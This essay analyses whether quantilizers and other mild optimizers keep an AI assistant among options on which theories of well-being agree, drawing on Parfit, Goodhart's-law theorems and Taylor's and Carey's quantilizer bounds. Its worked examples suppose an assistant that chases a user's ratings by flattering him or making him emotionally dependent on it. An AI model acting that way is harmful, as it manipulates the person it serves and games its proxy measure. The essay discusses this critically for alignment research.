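# Whether mild optimization keeps an AI assistant where theories of well-being agree

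## Three theories of well-being and the proposal to stay where they agree

A person's well-being is what is ultimately good for that person, unlike things such as money, which are good only for what they bring. Philosophers have proposed several theories of what well-being is. These theories largely agree about everyday choices but disagree about strange ones, such as whether to spend one's life inside a machine that produces pleasant experiences.

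Mild optimization is any method that improves a score while limiting how hard it searches or how far it departs from ordinary options. Artificial intelligence researchers study such methods because a score that tracks what people care about fairly well over familiar options may track it badly over unfamiliar ones. The proposal is that an AI assistant that optimizes only mildly might stay among the options on which the theories of well-being agree. If so, nobody would have to decide which theory is true before building it.

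### Parfit's classification

Derek Parfit (1984) divided theories of well-being into three kinds in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, this division has become standard. According to hedonism, a life goes well for a person to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. On desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that it fulfils the person's desires, or the desires the person would have if well informed. On objective-list theory, some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Parfit's sample list also includes bad things, such as being deceived, being manipulated and losing one's liberty.

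Suppose a man has a painful infection that antibiotics would clear. A hedonist recommends the antibiotics because they will stop the pain. A desire theorist recommends them because the man wants the pain gone and wants to get back to whatever the infection interrupted. An objective-list theorist who counts health as a good recommends them because they will restore his health.

The same man has spent four years writing a poor novel. He has told his friends that he would rather know if it is bad, but one of them tells him it is wonderful. He believes her and dies content without learning the truth. Hedonism implies that the lie made his life better, while desire theory implies that it made his life worse, because he wanted not to be deceived. Parfit used a similar case to distinguish a form of hedonism that counts only preferences about what a person can detect by introspection from what he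 called the Success Theory, which counts all of a person's preferences about his own life. An objective-list theory that includes deception among the bad things also implies that the lie made his life worse.

The disagreement depends on the man continuing to believe the lie. If he had sent the book to forty agents and all of them had refused it, the hedonist would probably have agreed with the other two. Much everyday agreement between the theories arises because false comfort tends not to last, people tend to want things that are worth having, and they tend to enjoy getting what they want. These regularities of human life have exceptions, and the first would no longer hold if an adviser were skilled enough to keep people believing a lie.

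Each of the three names also covers several theories, which can disagree. Parfit imagined offering someone an injection of an addictive drug that gives no pleasure but produces a very strong desire for another dose every morning, with ample supplies always available. A theory that adds up all fulfilled desires implies that the injection benefits the person. A theory that counts only desires about one's life as a whole implies the opposite, since nearly everyone would prefer not to become an addict. Parfit favoured the second theory. The case is relevant to any adviser who can create desires as well as help fulfil them.

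Guy Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, doubts that the threefold division is right. He argues that hedonists and objective-list theorists both specify which things are good for people, and that the hedonist's list has only one item. Desire theory instead explains why something is good for someone, and the person's desires determine what is on the list. Fletcher's own list has six entries (achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue) but no weights, so two people could accept all six and still disagree about whether a friendship is worth giving up for an achievement. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* similarly objects that the term "hedonism" does not distinguish between tranquillity, the balance of pleasure over pain, satisfaction with life and a stable emotional condition. The threefold division is still adequate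 for testing whether theories agree, as long as a single score for each theory is treated as a simplification.

### Agreement on direction, order and size

H, D and O are the scores that hedonism, desire theory and objective-list theory give an option, and the starting point is the life the man has now. The theories can agree about an option in at least three ways.

The three theories agree on direction when H, D and O are all higher than at the starting point, or all lower. The agreement region is the set of options that meet this condition. It includes options that are worse on every theory, so an assistant trying to help has to aim for the part where H, D and O are all higher.

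They agree on order when, of two options that both improve on the starting point, every theory puts the same one ahead.

Agreement on size is harder to define because the theories share no unit. Nobody can compare four points of pleasure with three points of fulfilled desire. But each theory fixes the ratio between one gain and another, and the theories agree on size when those ratios match. Some invented figures, with the starting point at zero, show how theories can agree in one of the three ways but not another.

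| Option | H | D | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing the infection | +8 | +7 | +3 |
| Treating his insomnia | +4 | +3 | +2 |
| Taking a better-paid job | +1 | +6 | +1 |

Every option in the table passes the test of direction. Clearing the infection is also better than the better-paid job on all three theories, but it is eight times as good according to hedonism and barely better according to desire theory. The theories disagree even on the order of the job and relieving the insomnia, since better sleep ranks higher on hedonism and objective-list theory, while the job ranks higher on desire theory. The job therefore passes the test of direction but fails the other two tests.

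Some data support this pattern. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) pairs hedonism with measures of momentary mood, and the version of desire theory about whole lives with measures of life satisfaction. The two measures tend to agree on what is good or bad for people, but a high income does more for life satisfaction than for mood. The institute also expects a person who is happy, successful, wise and loved to have high well-being on every plausible theory, though it calls present knowledge of how the theories' priorities differ far from complete. This is fair support for the claim that the theories agree on whether something is good or bad for a person, but they may disagree on how good or bad it is. Such disagreements can lead them to rank two good things differently, which matters when a person can pursue only one.

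The size of a gain or loss also matters because the outcome of advice is nearly always uncertain. Suppose the man is thinking of raising an old grievance with his brother, and such a talk mends the relationship three times in four and ruptures it one time in four. On all three theories, mending the relationship is a gain and rupturing it is a loss. Suppose the gain is 2 and the loss is 8 on hedonism, while on desire theory they are 4 and 8. The expected change is then 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 8 = −0.5 on hedonism, and 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8 = +1 on desire theory. Hedonism therefore favors staying silent and desire theory favors speaking, even though they agree on which outcome is a gain and which is a loss.

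### An assistant that advises one person for six months

Now suppose the adviser is an AI assistant that the man consults most evenings for six months about his novel, his sleep, the job and his brother. Each of the assistant's options is a whole course of advice over those six months, together with the life that follows from it.

The assistant cannot observe H, D or O. It optimizes a proxy U, a measurable score that stands in for what its designers care about. Let U be the average of the ratings the man gives at the end of each conversation. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such signals work when a user can judge success at once, as with code that runs, and fail when people ask for help with relationships and hard decisions, where the answer they welcome often differs from the one that is useful. They want providers to offer at least one optional mode that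 aims at longer-term outcomes: less regret, progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs.

Anderson and colleagues decline to commit to any single philosophical theory of well-being, but a designer who follows them may not be able to stay neutral for long. A hedonist cares about regret because it hurts. Progress towards goals is close to what a desire theorist counts. Accurate beliefs that are neither pleasant nor wanted matter for their own sake only to an objective list theorist who counts knowledge as a good. Whoever decides how many points of regret to trade for a point of accuracy has therefore taken a side, perhaps without noticing, and the improved measure that Anderson and colleagues suggest would still only be a proxy for well-being.

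A mild optimizer starts from a base distribution, B, which is the range of ordinary options and how often each occurs. Here B can be the advice that friends and competent counsellors give to people in the man's position. Some of this advice is blunt, much of it is bland, and some of it is flattery.

Optimization strength is how selective the assistant is relative to B. An assistant that takes one course of advice at random from B does not optimize. If the assistant instead draws n courses and keeps the one with the highest U, its choice falls on average in the top 1/(n+1) of B, which is the top tenth for nine draws and the top thousandth for 999. An assistant that composes new advice to raise U may go outside B.

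Even selection within B can change what the man hears. Suppose that 2% of B is flattery of the sort he said he did not want, and that he rates it above everything else. It is ordinary flattery, the kind friends offer every week. One random draw is flattery 2% of the time, the best of ten draws 18% of the time, and the best of fifty 64% of the time.

### The argument and its weak points

The proposal can now take the form of an argument.

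1. The three theories agree about ordinary options.
2. Strong optimization leaves the ordinary range.
3. Mild optimization does not.
4. So a mild optimizer need not know which theory is true.

The first premise comes from writers on well-being, and the other two come from researchers on limited optimization. The conclusion is an inference from combining the three premises, and neither group's authority supports it.

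Premise 1 depends partly on how far pleasure and satisfaction already diverge in typical lives, which survey evidence can test. Premise 2 raises the question of why the theories' verdicts should separate as optimization gets stronger, which the writer Scott Alexander pictured as a transit map whose lines share a track and then fork. Premise 3 is a claim about engineering. It depends on whether advice stays ordinary under a quantilizer (an agent that picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution ranked by the proxy), a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of a model, or a rule of accepting whatever is good enough on every theory. What happened to users when developers made small changes to real assistants is also relevant. Someone who accepts the conclusion still has to ask how much benefit is lost through this restraint.

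Premise 1 faces two difficulties even before we consider that evidence. First, the word "agree" is ambiguous. If it means agreement on direction, the assistant can at most avoid making the man worse off on any theory, and only where outcomes are fairly certain. It would still have to choose between his sleep and his salary. Second, the theories disagree about the flattery, even though it lies well inside the ordinary range. Premise 1 can therefore hold only for most of B, and the argument needs some assurance that optimizing the proxy won't favor the part where the theories disagree.

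Parfit rejected a similar defence of desire theories. He took from John Rawls the case of a man who could make great progress in useful mathematics but prefers to count blades of grass. Desire theorists might reply that such people are imaginary and that their theory gives the right answer in actual cases. Parfit answered that anyone who admits the theory fails in the imagined case has already given it up. This objection does not apply to the proposal about assistants, which makes no claim about which theory is true and needs only that the theories agree about the options the assistant will in fact choose. But the case would become a practical problem for the proposal if an assistant could talk someone into a lifetime of counting grass.

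Agreement may also be valuable for reasons other than caution. Parfit closed with a composite view, on which it is good for someone to have knowledge, mutual love and the like while strongly wanting just these things. Pleasure in many other things would then have no value, and neither would knowledge without any pleasure. If that is right, an option that improves a life on all three theories is more likely to be a real benefit than one that scores very highly on a single theory.

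Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) offer a hopeful version of the same idea for AI in *Positive Alignment*, a paper whose contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper calls for systems that actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. It sorts accounts of the good life into four families: hedonic theories, theories of desire satisfaction, objective lists, and perfectionism, which holds that a good life consists in virtue and the excellent exercise of human capacities. Laukkonen and colleagues don't choose among these families, and they expect the elements to reinforce one another in a "virtuous cycle", in which developing virtues helps people reach meaningful goals, and reaching those goals brings satisfaction and happiness.

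This supports premise 1 less than it seems to, because the cycle is a causal account of a life that goes well, with no estimate of how often lives go that way. The perseverance that finished the man's novel may also have made him lose sleep and some of his brother's goodwill. Laukkonen and colleagues also write that the dimensions of flourishing "do not reliably align with one another" and trade off differently across cultures, social positions and stages of life. They warn that a system trained towards a single proxy, such as happiness or productivity, may distort what it is meant to serve.

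Their remedy differs from mild optimization. They say much existing safety work leaves systems in a wide zone that is neither unsafe nor reliably good for anyone. They want developers to move beyond it by building systems that can represent several conceptions of the good and reason about the trade-offs among them. Such a system needs some view of how much each good counts, and the numbered argument was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

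## Why the theories' verdicts separate as optimization gets stronger

According to premise 2, strong optimization goes outside the ordinary range of options. This favours mild optimization only if the theories disagree more outside that range and the extra disagreement could harm the man. A general fact about correlated quantities implies that the theories disagree more at the extremes. But this extra disagreement is mostly harmless, so the case for mild optimization has to rest on something else.

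### The best option on one measure is rarely the best on another

Taller men tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest men are not the best players. Similarly, the fastest servers in tennis history were not the best players of their time. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis 2015) explains this pattern with a picture. We can draw the same picture for courses of advice, with each course as a point, H on the horizontal axis and D on the vertical. If H and D are correlated, the points fill a tilted ellipse. The upper right end of an ellipse is rounded, so the rightmost point is not the highest point.

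Lewis also gives a toy model. Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are independent. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, about 500 are three above. The ten will probably be near average in conscientiousness. Among the 500, a few will be two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and they will be richer than the ten. The most intelligent people are therefore not the richest, even though more intelligence never reduces wealth in the model. Lewis thinks cases where more of a trait does harm are also common, as when extra height makes a player less agile.

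In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, Alexander applies the point to happiness. Children learn the word from clear cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. These cases fit several definitions, including rating one's life highly and feeling a lot of positive emotion. Two people can therefore learn different definitions and still give the same answer to 99.9% of questions. They discover the difference only on questions such as whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier, because the survey rankings Alexander cites depend on the measure used. He thinks moral systems are similar, because people fitted all of them to the same familiar judgements, such as that stealing from the poor is wrong.

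If philosophers developed theories of well-being in the same way, the agreement over the man's antibiotics is weaker evidence than it looks. Philosophers would have rejected any theory on which clearing a painful infection did him no good, which is partly why the remaining theories agree about such cases. Agreement produced this way is no reason to expect the theories to agree about cases nobody used as a test.

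### When the correlation holds all the way up

Suppose that H and D are jointly normal across the courses of advice in B, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is 0.6, a figure invented for illustration. Then D equals 0.6 × H plus a remainder that is independent of H and has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8.

| H | Expected D | Gap | Chance that D is below average |
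|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 23% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 7% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1% |

The gap grows steadily, which is what people usually mean by "the tails come apart." The chance in the last column shrinks because expected D rises with H while the spread around it stays at 0.8. At H = 3, expected D is above average by 2.25 times that spread.

The same thing happens when an assistant picks the best of n courses by H. With ten courses, the chosen course has an average H of about 1.54 and an average D of about 0.92. With a thousand, the averages are about 3.24 and 1.94. A desire theorist choosing from the same thousand would have found a course with a D of about 3.24, so by that theorist's standards the assistant's choice is 1.3 standard deviations worse than the best available. It is still much better than the average course, and better than what the assistant would have found among ten.

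In this case, stronger optimization widens the disagreement about which option is best, but it also makes the chosen option more likely to be an improvement according to both theories. Adding objective-list theory doesn't change this. If O also has a correlation of 0.6 with H, the chance that at least one of D and O is below average is at most 45% at H = 1, 13% at H = 2 and 2.4% at H = 3.

Agreement on order does get worse. The correlation between H and D is only about 0.32 among courses with H above 1, and about 0.20 among those with H above 3. In a shortlist of the tenth of courses with the highest H + D, the correlation is negative, at about −0.2. Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox. A reader pointed it out in a comment on the version of the essay that Lewis posted to the forum LessWrong in 2014, noting that if a diagonal line cuts off the top right corner of such a plot,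 the points in that corner slope downward. An assistant that showed the man only its best suggestions would make pleasure and getting what he wants seem opposed, although they go together across the whole of B.

The table also treats the average course as the starting point, which understates the risk if the man's present life is better than average. If his life is one standard deviation above average on both theories, a course with H = 2 has a 40% chance of being worse than his present life on desire theory, and a course with H = 3 has a 16% chance. The chance still falls as H rises, but it takes a higher H to reach the same level.

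None of this supports mild optimization. Lewis observes that the best bet is still the option one estimates to be best, just as one should bet on a 6'11" player over a 6'4" one. If H and D were related in this way, an assistant that optimized only mildly would lose expected benefit on both theories and gain no protection.

### When the relation changes at the extreme

Alexander ends up doubting that the ellipse fits morality. The man with the strongest grip still has strong arms, but a universe converted into nervous tissue in a state of euphoria, which some utilitarians might rank first, is in Alexander's phrase "completely abominable" on a religious view, rather than second-best. He compares morality instead to a map of the Bay Area's transit system. All the lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which train a passenger boards. Beyond West Oakland, the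 Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

Alexander adds that the divergence between theories is a problem only for ethical subjectivists like himself, who think that morality has to do with people's own conception of it. Someone who believes in an objective answer can just do what is actually right. This is little help to the designer of an AI assistant, who may be certain that exactly one theory of well-being is true but have no idea which. That designer would still want to know how strongly the assistant can optimize before the theories disagree.

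A small change to the worked example turns the ellipse into a fork. Now 999 of every 1,000 courses follow the relation above. The remaining one makes the man very happy by making him dependent on his evening conversations with the assistant, and he gives up the novel and stops seeing his brother. This course has an H of 4 and a D of −3. The assistant again picks the course with the highest H out of n.

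| Courses compared | Chance of picking the dependent life | Average D without such courses | Average D with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 9% | 1.50 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 61% | 1.94 | −1.07 |

Up to a hundred courses, searching harder still helps on average. At a thousand, it does more harm than good on desire theory, even though the assistant never left B. The correlation between H and D across all courses falls only from 0.60 to 0.58. A survey of ordinary lives that found a correlation of about 0.6 would therefore give no evidence of which of the two situations the assistant was in.

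Researchers discuss both patterns as forms of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The ellipse illustrates *regressional Goodhart*. An option chosen for its high score owes part of that score to factors unrelated to the goal, so it tends to do less well on the goal than on the score. *Extremal Goodhart* occurs when the search goes so far beyond familiar options that the relation between score and goal changes.

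The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the extremal argument in *An even deeper atheism*. Once scores on a slightly wrong utility function stop correlating with true value, a maximal score is no evidence about true value, so one should expect the result to be about as valuable as a random point in the space searched. Anyone who thinks most arrangements of matter are worthless should therefore expect that the result will probably be worthless too. Carlsmith says the argument is not airtight, and that its defenders need to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down.

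### How the tail of the error decides the outcome

Mathematical work on Goodhart's law supplies part of what is missing. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the proxy as U = G + error, where G is the true goal. They study what happens to G as one keeps only options with higher and higher U. In most of their theorems, the error is independent of G, and the result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. For a normal distribution, an error above six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one above three. For a power law, doubling the size of the error divides its probability by a fixed factor, which can be as small as five or six.

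When goal and error are both normal, the goal keeps improving, although the correlation between proxy and goal among the surviving options slowly falls to zero. When the goal has an upper limit and the error is exponential, the goal improves for a while and then stays level, however strong the selection. When the goal has limits and the error follows a power law, the goal improves and then eventually falls back to its average before any selection. This happens because a very high score can come either from a good option with a modest error or from any option with an enormous one. If enormous errors are common enough, they produce nearly all the top scores, and those scores then carry almost no information about the goal.

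If the goal is also thick-tailed, the result depends on how its tail compares with the error's. If the error's tail is sufficiently thinner, extreme scores mostly reflect extreme goodness and the proxy becomes an excellent guide, but if it is much thicker, the proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top options.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough rule from the thick-tailed cases. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, one should select no more narrowly than the top 49% of options. With 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995, and no one has a measure of well-being that good. The rule does not apply to normally distributed errors, for which a correlation of 0.6 was enough to make hard selection worthwhile.

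In the independent cases, selection does harm only by losing gains it had already made. It can never push the expected goal below the average of B. If the error is independent of the goal, a better option is at least as likely as a worse one to pass any cutoff, so the options that pass are on average no worse than the rest. A thick-tailed source of pleasure unrelated to D would therefore return the theories' agreement on direction to what it is for a course picked at random. For the man to be reliably worse off on desire theory, high H has to come with low D, as it did in the dependent life.

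El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that, with this kind of dependence, selecting for higher scores can lower the expected value of the goal without limit. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a thicker tail where the goal is worse. Checking only the average error and its variance would therefore not reveal the problem.

They also simulate a simple system that recommends content to a user for 100 rounds. After each round, the user asks for more or less of some quality, and these requests reflect both the user's real preferences and the content recommended so far. The measure of satisfaction underestimates how much past content shifts the user's preferences, but is otherwise correct. Across 100,000 candidate systems, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The system that scored best on the measure scored 986 on the true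 goal, while the best available system scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider such a simple model compelling evidence about real systems. But it resembles the assistant in one important way, because the man's ratings after six months will depend partly on what the assistant has taught him to like.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that goal and error are independent. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, dependence between them changes little. The expected goal still rises without limit as its correlation with the proxy fades, which the paper calls the benign form of the law. The worked example fits this case. With H as the proxy for D and H − D as the error, the paper's formula gives a slope of 0.6, as in the first table.

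Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example pairs an exponential goal with a thick-tailed error, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is small. Optimizing the proxy then drives the expected goal to zero, the lowest value it can take. Surprisingly, it gets there faster when the error has a thinner tail. The relationship between error and goal can therefore matter more than how large the errors get. The researchers also cite a result that thick tails can defeat penalties on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. They call for empirical work on how common such tails are in real applications.

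That work has not been done, but *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the harmful outcome is plausibly the default under strong optimization, because the better outcomes need narrow conditions that real errors are unlikely to meet, and because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. That uncertainty about the breaking point is a good reason for caution. The claim about the default is harder to assess, since the theorems with the worst outcomes also rely on special constructions. The goal falls to its minimum only if there is a particular dependence between the error and the goal, and we would need a reason to expect that dependence in human lives.

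### Trade-offs at the limit of what a life can hold

One such reason is that time and energy are limited. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth studies a model in which the world has several features, each feature requires resources, and the proxy counts only some of them. Maximizing the proxy drives every feature it leaves out to the lowest possible level, because any resources used for those features could go to the ones it counts.

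This alone does not imply that the result is bad, and Neth examines what further assumptions would. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who introduced the model, proposed a technical condition called Compactness, which requires the feasible options above any given level of value to form a closed and bounded set. Neth finds this condition too weak, because the neglected features may have a minimum high enough that the outcome is still better than the starting point, and also too strong, because it rules out any theory on which there is a limit to how bad things can get.

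He proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state that is best overall, at least one feature that the proxy ignores is above its minimum. If so, maximizing the proxy never reaches the best state.
- *Actual Balance*: at least one ignored feature is above its minimum now, and any feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. If so, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing.

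Actual Balance depends only on how states rank against each other, so it suits theories of well-being that have no common unit. It is also plausible in the man's case. Many objective-list theorists would say that any life without friends, however pleasant, is worse than his current one. On such a theory, maximizing his pleasure will eventually harm him if the search can go far enough to remove his friends.

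Neth's example has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), with value x + y and the resource limit 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. We can treat x as pleasure and y as friendship, with H counting only pleasure and O counting both. At the starting point of x = 3 and y = 3, O is 6. Pleasure can rise to about 3.58 without reducing friendship, because some resources were unused, and this raises O to about 6.58. After that, each gain in pleasure reduces friendship. O is back at 6 when pleasure reaches 4. When pleasure reaches its maximum of about 4.25, friendship is 0 and O is also about 4.25.

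In this example, H and O agree that things are better than at the start for the first four-fifths of the possible gain in pleasure, and disagree for the last fifth. An optimizer that stopped before the last fifth would have kept their agreement, as the proposal requires. But the result depends a good deal on the starting point. From x = 2 and y = 2, with O at 4, even the life of pure pleasure is a slight improvement, so a narrow optimizer is less of a danger to a lonely and unhappy man than to a contented one.

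Neth stresses that his results concern the long run and do not show how soon the damage begins. He considers a remedy he calls "chill optimization", which is to optimize a proxy until things start getting worse and then stop. This requires someone who can tell when that happens. If the theories have already begun to disagree, a hedonist and an objective-list theorist watching the man will disagree about whether things are getting worse.

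### Which picture fits theories of well-being

The best argument for the ellipse is that pleasure, fulfilled desire and the goods on objective lists share many causes. Sleep, health, money and good company tend to raise all of them. When many small influences like these add up, a roughly normal distribution is a reasonable guess, and under that distribution an option that is outstanding on one theory is likely to be good on the others. Alexander's Finns and Costa Ricans are consistent with this, since both are far better off than his prisoner on every measure.

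The theories may even agree more at the bad end of the scale. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Why the tails come apart* noted that stock market sectors that move more or less separately in normal times fall together in a crisis. Severe depression similarly takes away pleasure, the fulfilment of desires, friendships and achievement all at once. It is harder to think of a single cause that raises all of them unusually high.

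The argument for separation is that the theories agree only while people depend on shared causes of the different things the theories value. Hedonism values friendship only as a source of pleasure, so someone who found a stronger source could do without friends. Desire theory allows a similar shortcut where desires are easy to create, as in Parfit's injection example. A powerful optimizer would be good at finding such shortcuts because they are easier ways to raise the score. Neth's model suggests that even without shortcuts, limited hours will eventually force a choice.

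Carlsmith applies the worry to differences between humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had described futures he considered ruined, including one where people repeat a single perfect experience forever and one where they live inside experience machines. Carlsmith replies that several of his own friends would endorse such futures. Classical utilitarians and people who care only about preventing suffering have the same kind of bodies and share a culture and even blogs, but the utilitarians' ideal is boundless bliss, while the other group's ideal is compatible with an empty universe. Carlsmith asks what protects humans from each other if small differences in values are enough to ruin everything under extreme optimization.

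One possible answer is that people would converge if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He also points out that anyone who takes the opposite view far enough must distrust every other person, and finally their own future self after reading a book or falling in love. He doesn't accept that conclusion. He expects that a great many humans would do far better than a machine that cared only about paperclips, and he observes that people live together tolerably well in part because none of them gets to optimize the whole world.

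His examples of sharp conflict involve someone remaking the universe, whereas the man's assistant can only talk with him in the evenings for six months. The ellipse is probably the better guide for most of what friends and counsellors might say to him, and there timid advice would help him less. The fork is more likely where advice raises his ratings by changing what he wants or whom he relies on. Such courses of action may be rare in B and still determine the outcome, as the dependent life did.

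## Quantilization: choosing at random among the better ordinary options

An assistant that searches hard for the highest score picks courses like the dependent life far more often than people do. One remedy is to cap how much more often than people it can pick any option. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent with such a cap in a 2016 workshop paper and called it a quantilizer.

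### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a base distribution B, a proxy U and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It then follows four steps:

1. Rank the options in B by U, with the highest first.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up how often each option occurs in B, and stop when the total reaches q.
3. Discard everything below that point.
4. Pick one of the remaining options at random, in proportion to how often it occurs in B.

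With q = 0.1, the man's assistant would pick from the tenth of ordinary advice that he would rate highest. With q = 1, it would discard nothing and imitate B. As q approaches 0, it would become a maximizer that chooses only among ordinary options.

MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, suggests weighting the options in B by how likely a human is to choose them. A commenter on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* describes how to build a rough version today. A developer trains a language model to imitate people, draws many answers from it, scores them to estimate where the top fraction begins, and then keeps drawing until an answer scores above that point. At q = 0.1, this last step takes ten draws on average. Another commenter expects such a system to perform too poorly to be useful. The main attraction of quantilizers is a short proof, and LessWrong's *Quantilization*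 describes them as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design.

### Why no expected cost grows by more than 1/q

Let B(a) be the probability of option a in the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The options that survive the cut have a total probability of q in B. Their new probabilities must add up to 1, so the quantilizer divides each old probability by q. A surviving option therefore has Q(a) = B(a)/q, and a discarded option has Q(a) = 0. If one option straddles the cutoff, its probability falls somewhere in between. In every case,

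Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all options gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ B(a)c(a).

The left side is the expected cost of using the quantilizer, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of imitating B. The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of B, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times that of B. The proof doesn't depend on what the cost is, so it also covers costs the designer never thought of.

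The flattery from the first section shows that these limits can be reached. It makes up 2% of B and gets the man's highest ratings, so a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would flatter him 4% of the time, one with q = 0.1 would do so 20% of the time, and one with q = 0.02 would always do so.

Taylor also proved that no other rule does better under the same constraint. Suppose a designer wants the expected value of every possible non-negative cost to stay within 1/q times its expected value under B. Then no option a can have a probability above B(a)/q, because a cost that fell on a alone would break the limit. Quantilization achieves the highest expected U under this cap by giving the top-ranked option its full allowance, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

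This result explains why a quantilizer chooses at random. An assistant that always picked the option at the 95th percentile would avoid the top of the ranking, but if that option made up a thousandth of B, the assistant would pick it a thousand times as often as people do, and any hidden harm would grow by the same factor. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, raises the same problem for agents that pick the single option with the best weighted sum of U and similarity to human behaviour. When the options form a continuum, each one has a probability of zero in B, so the potential harm from always picking the same one has no limit.

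A designer could also pick at random from the options between the 85th and 95th percentiles. This stays within the same cap as picking from the top tenth but gives a lower U. It would be an improvement if the harmful options were concentrated at the very top, but someone who knows nothing about which options are harmful has no reason to assume that.

### One quantilizer for three theories

Taylor's theorem is about costs in general. Neither she nor Carey applies it to rival theories of well-being, but that inference takes only one more step.

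Comparing U, H, D and O requires a common scale, such as standard deviations above or below the average of B. An option's shortfall on a theory is how far the theory's score falls below U, or zero if the score is at least U. If a piece of flattery has U = 3, H = 2, D = −1 and O = −2, its shortfalls are 1 on hedonism, 4 on desire theory and 5 on objective-list theory.

A shortfall is never negative, so the theorem applies to it. The quantilizer's average shortfall on hedonism is at most 1/q times the average under B, and the same is true of the other two theories. A single quantilizer satisfies all three limits, and its designer does not have to know which theory is true. The largest of the three shortfalls is also never negative, so the theorem limits it too. If it averages 0.2 under B, it averages at most 0.4 under a quantilizer with q = 0.5.

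Since D is never lower than U minus the shortfall, the limit on the shortfall gives a minimum for D:

expected D ≥ expected U − (average shortfall under B)/q.

The same formula holds for H and O. This is the best support so far for the idea that mild optimization doesn't require knowing which theory is true.

The guarantee is weak, however. Suppose U and D are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, like H and D in the earlier example. The average shortfall under B is then about 0.36. At q = 0.5, expected U is 0.80 and expected D is 0.48, but the guaranteed minimum for expected D is only 0.08. At q = 0.1, expected D is 1.05, but the guaranteed minimum is −1.81. The minimum is so much lower because it has to hold even if the same average shortfall is concentrated in the options with the highest U. A designer who suspects a fork has to take the guarantee seriously, but one who is sure that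 the relation is normal can ignore it and select much harder.

A designer who measures D in smaller units will find larger shortfalls on desire theory. The limit of 1/q holds on any scale, but how reassuring it is depends on the scale the designer chooses.

A quantilizer also does nothing to remove the disagreement already in B, and it can multiply that disagreement by up to 1/q. Suppose the cost is 1 for options outside the agreement region and 0 for options inside it. If 10% of B lies outside, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 could pick such options 20% of the time, and one with q = 0.1 could pick nothing else. The flattery example is a case of this kind. Survey evidence is needed to estimate how large the shortfalls are in ordinary lives.

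### When the proxy underrates some options

Taylor's guarantee needs a limit on the average shortfall. Carey's theorems show why it isn't enough for U to be right on average across B, with some options better than their ratings and others worse.

Carey writes the true value of an option as U plus an unknown error, which is positive when the proxy U underrates the option and negative when U overrates it. He assumes that the average error under B is no lower than −k, because someone giving instructions may leave things out but will usually do those things properly when demonstrating the task. He asks which strategy has the best guaranteed performance across all errors that fit this assumption.

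| What the error can be | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilizing | Expected U − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c | Maximizing U or imitating B | Highest U − c, or average U in B − k |
| Anything | Imitating B exactly | Average U in B − k |

When c is zero, the first row is Taylor's original case, in which the proxy never underrates anything. In the second row, the loss is limited, so the designer should either accept that risk and choose the option with the highest U, or avoid it by imitating B. A quantilizer falls between these two strategies, and its guarantee is worse than that of the better one.

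The third row is the most discouraging. Any departure from B makes some option more common and another rarer. The option that becomes more common could be disastrous and the rarer one wonderful, by amounts that cancel out under B. The average error under B would then be zero, but the departure could do any amount of harm.

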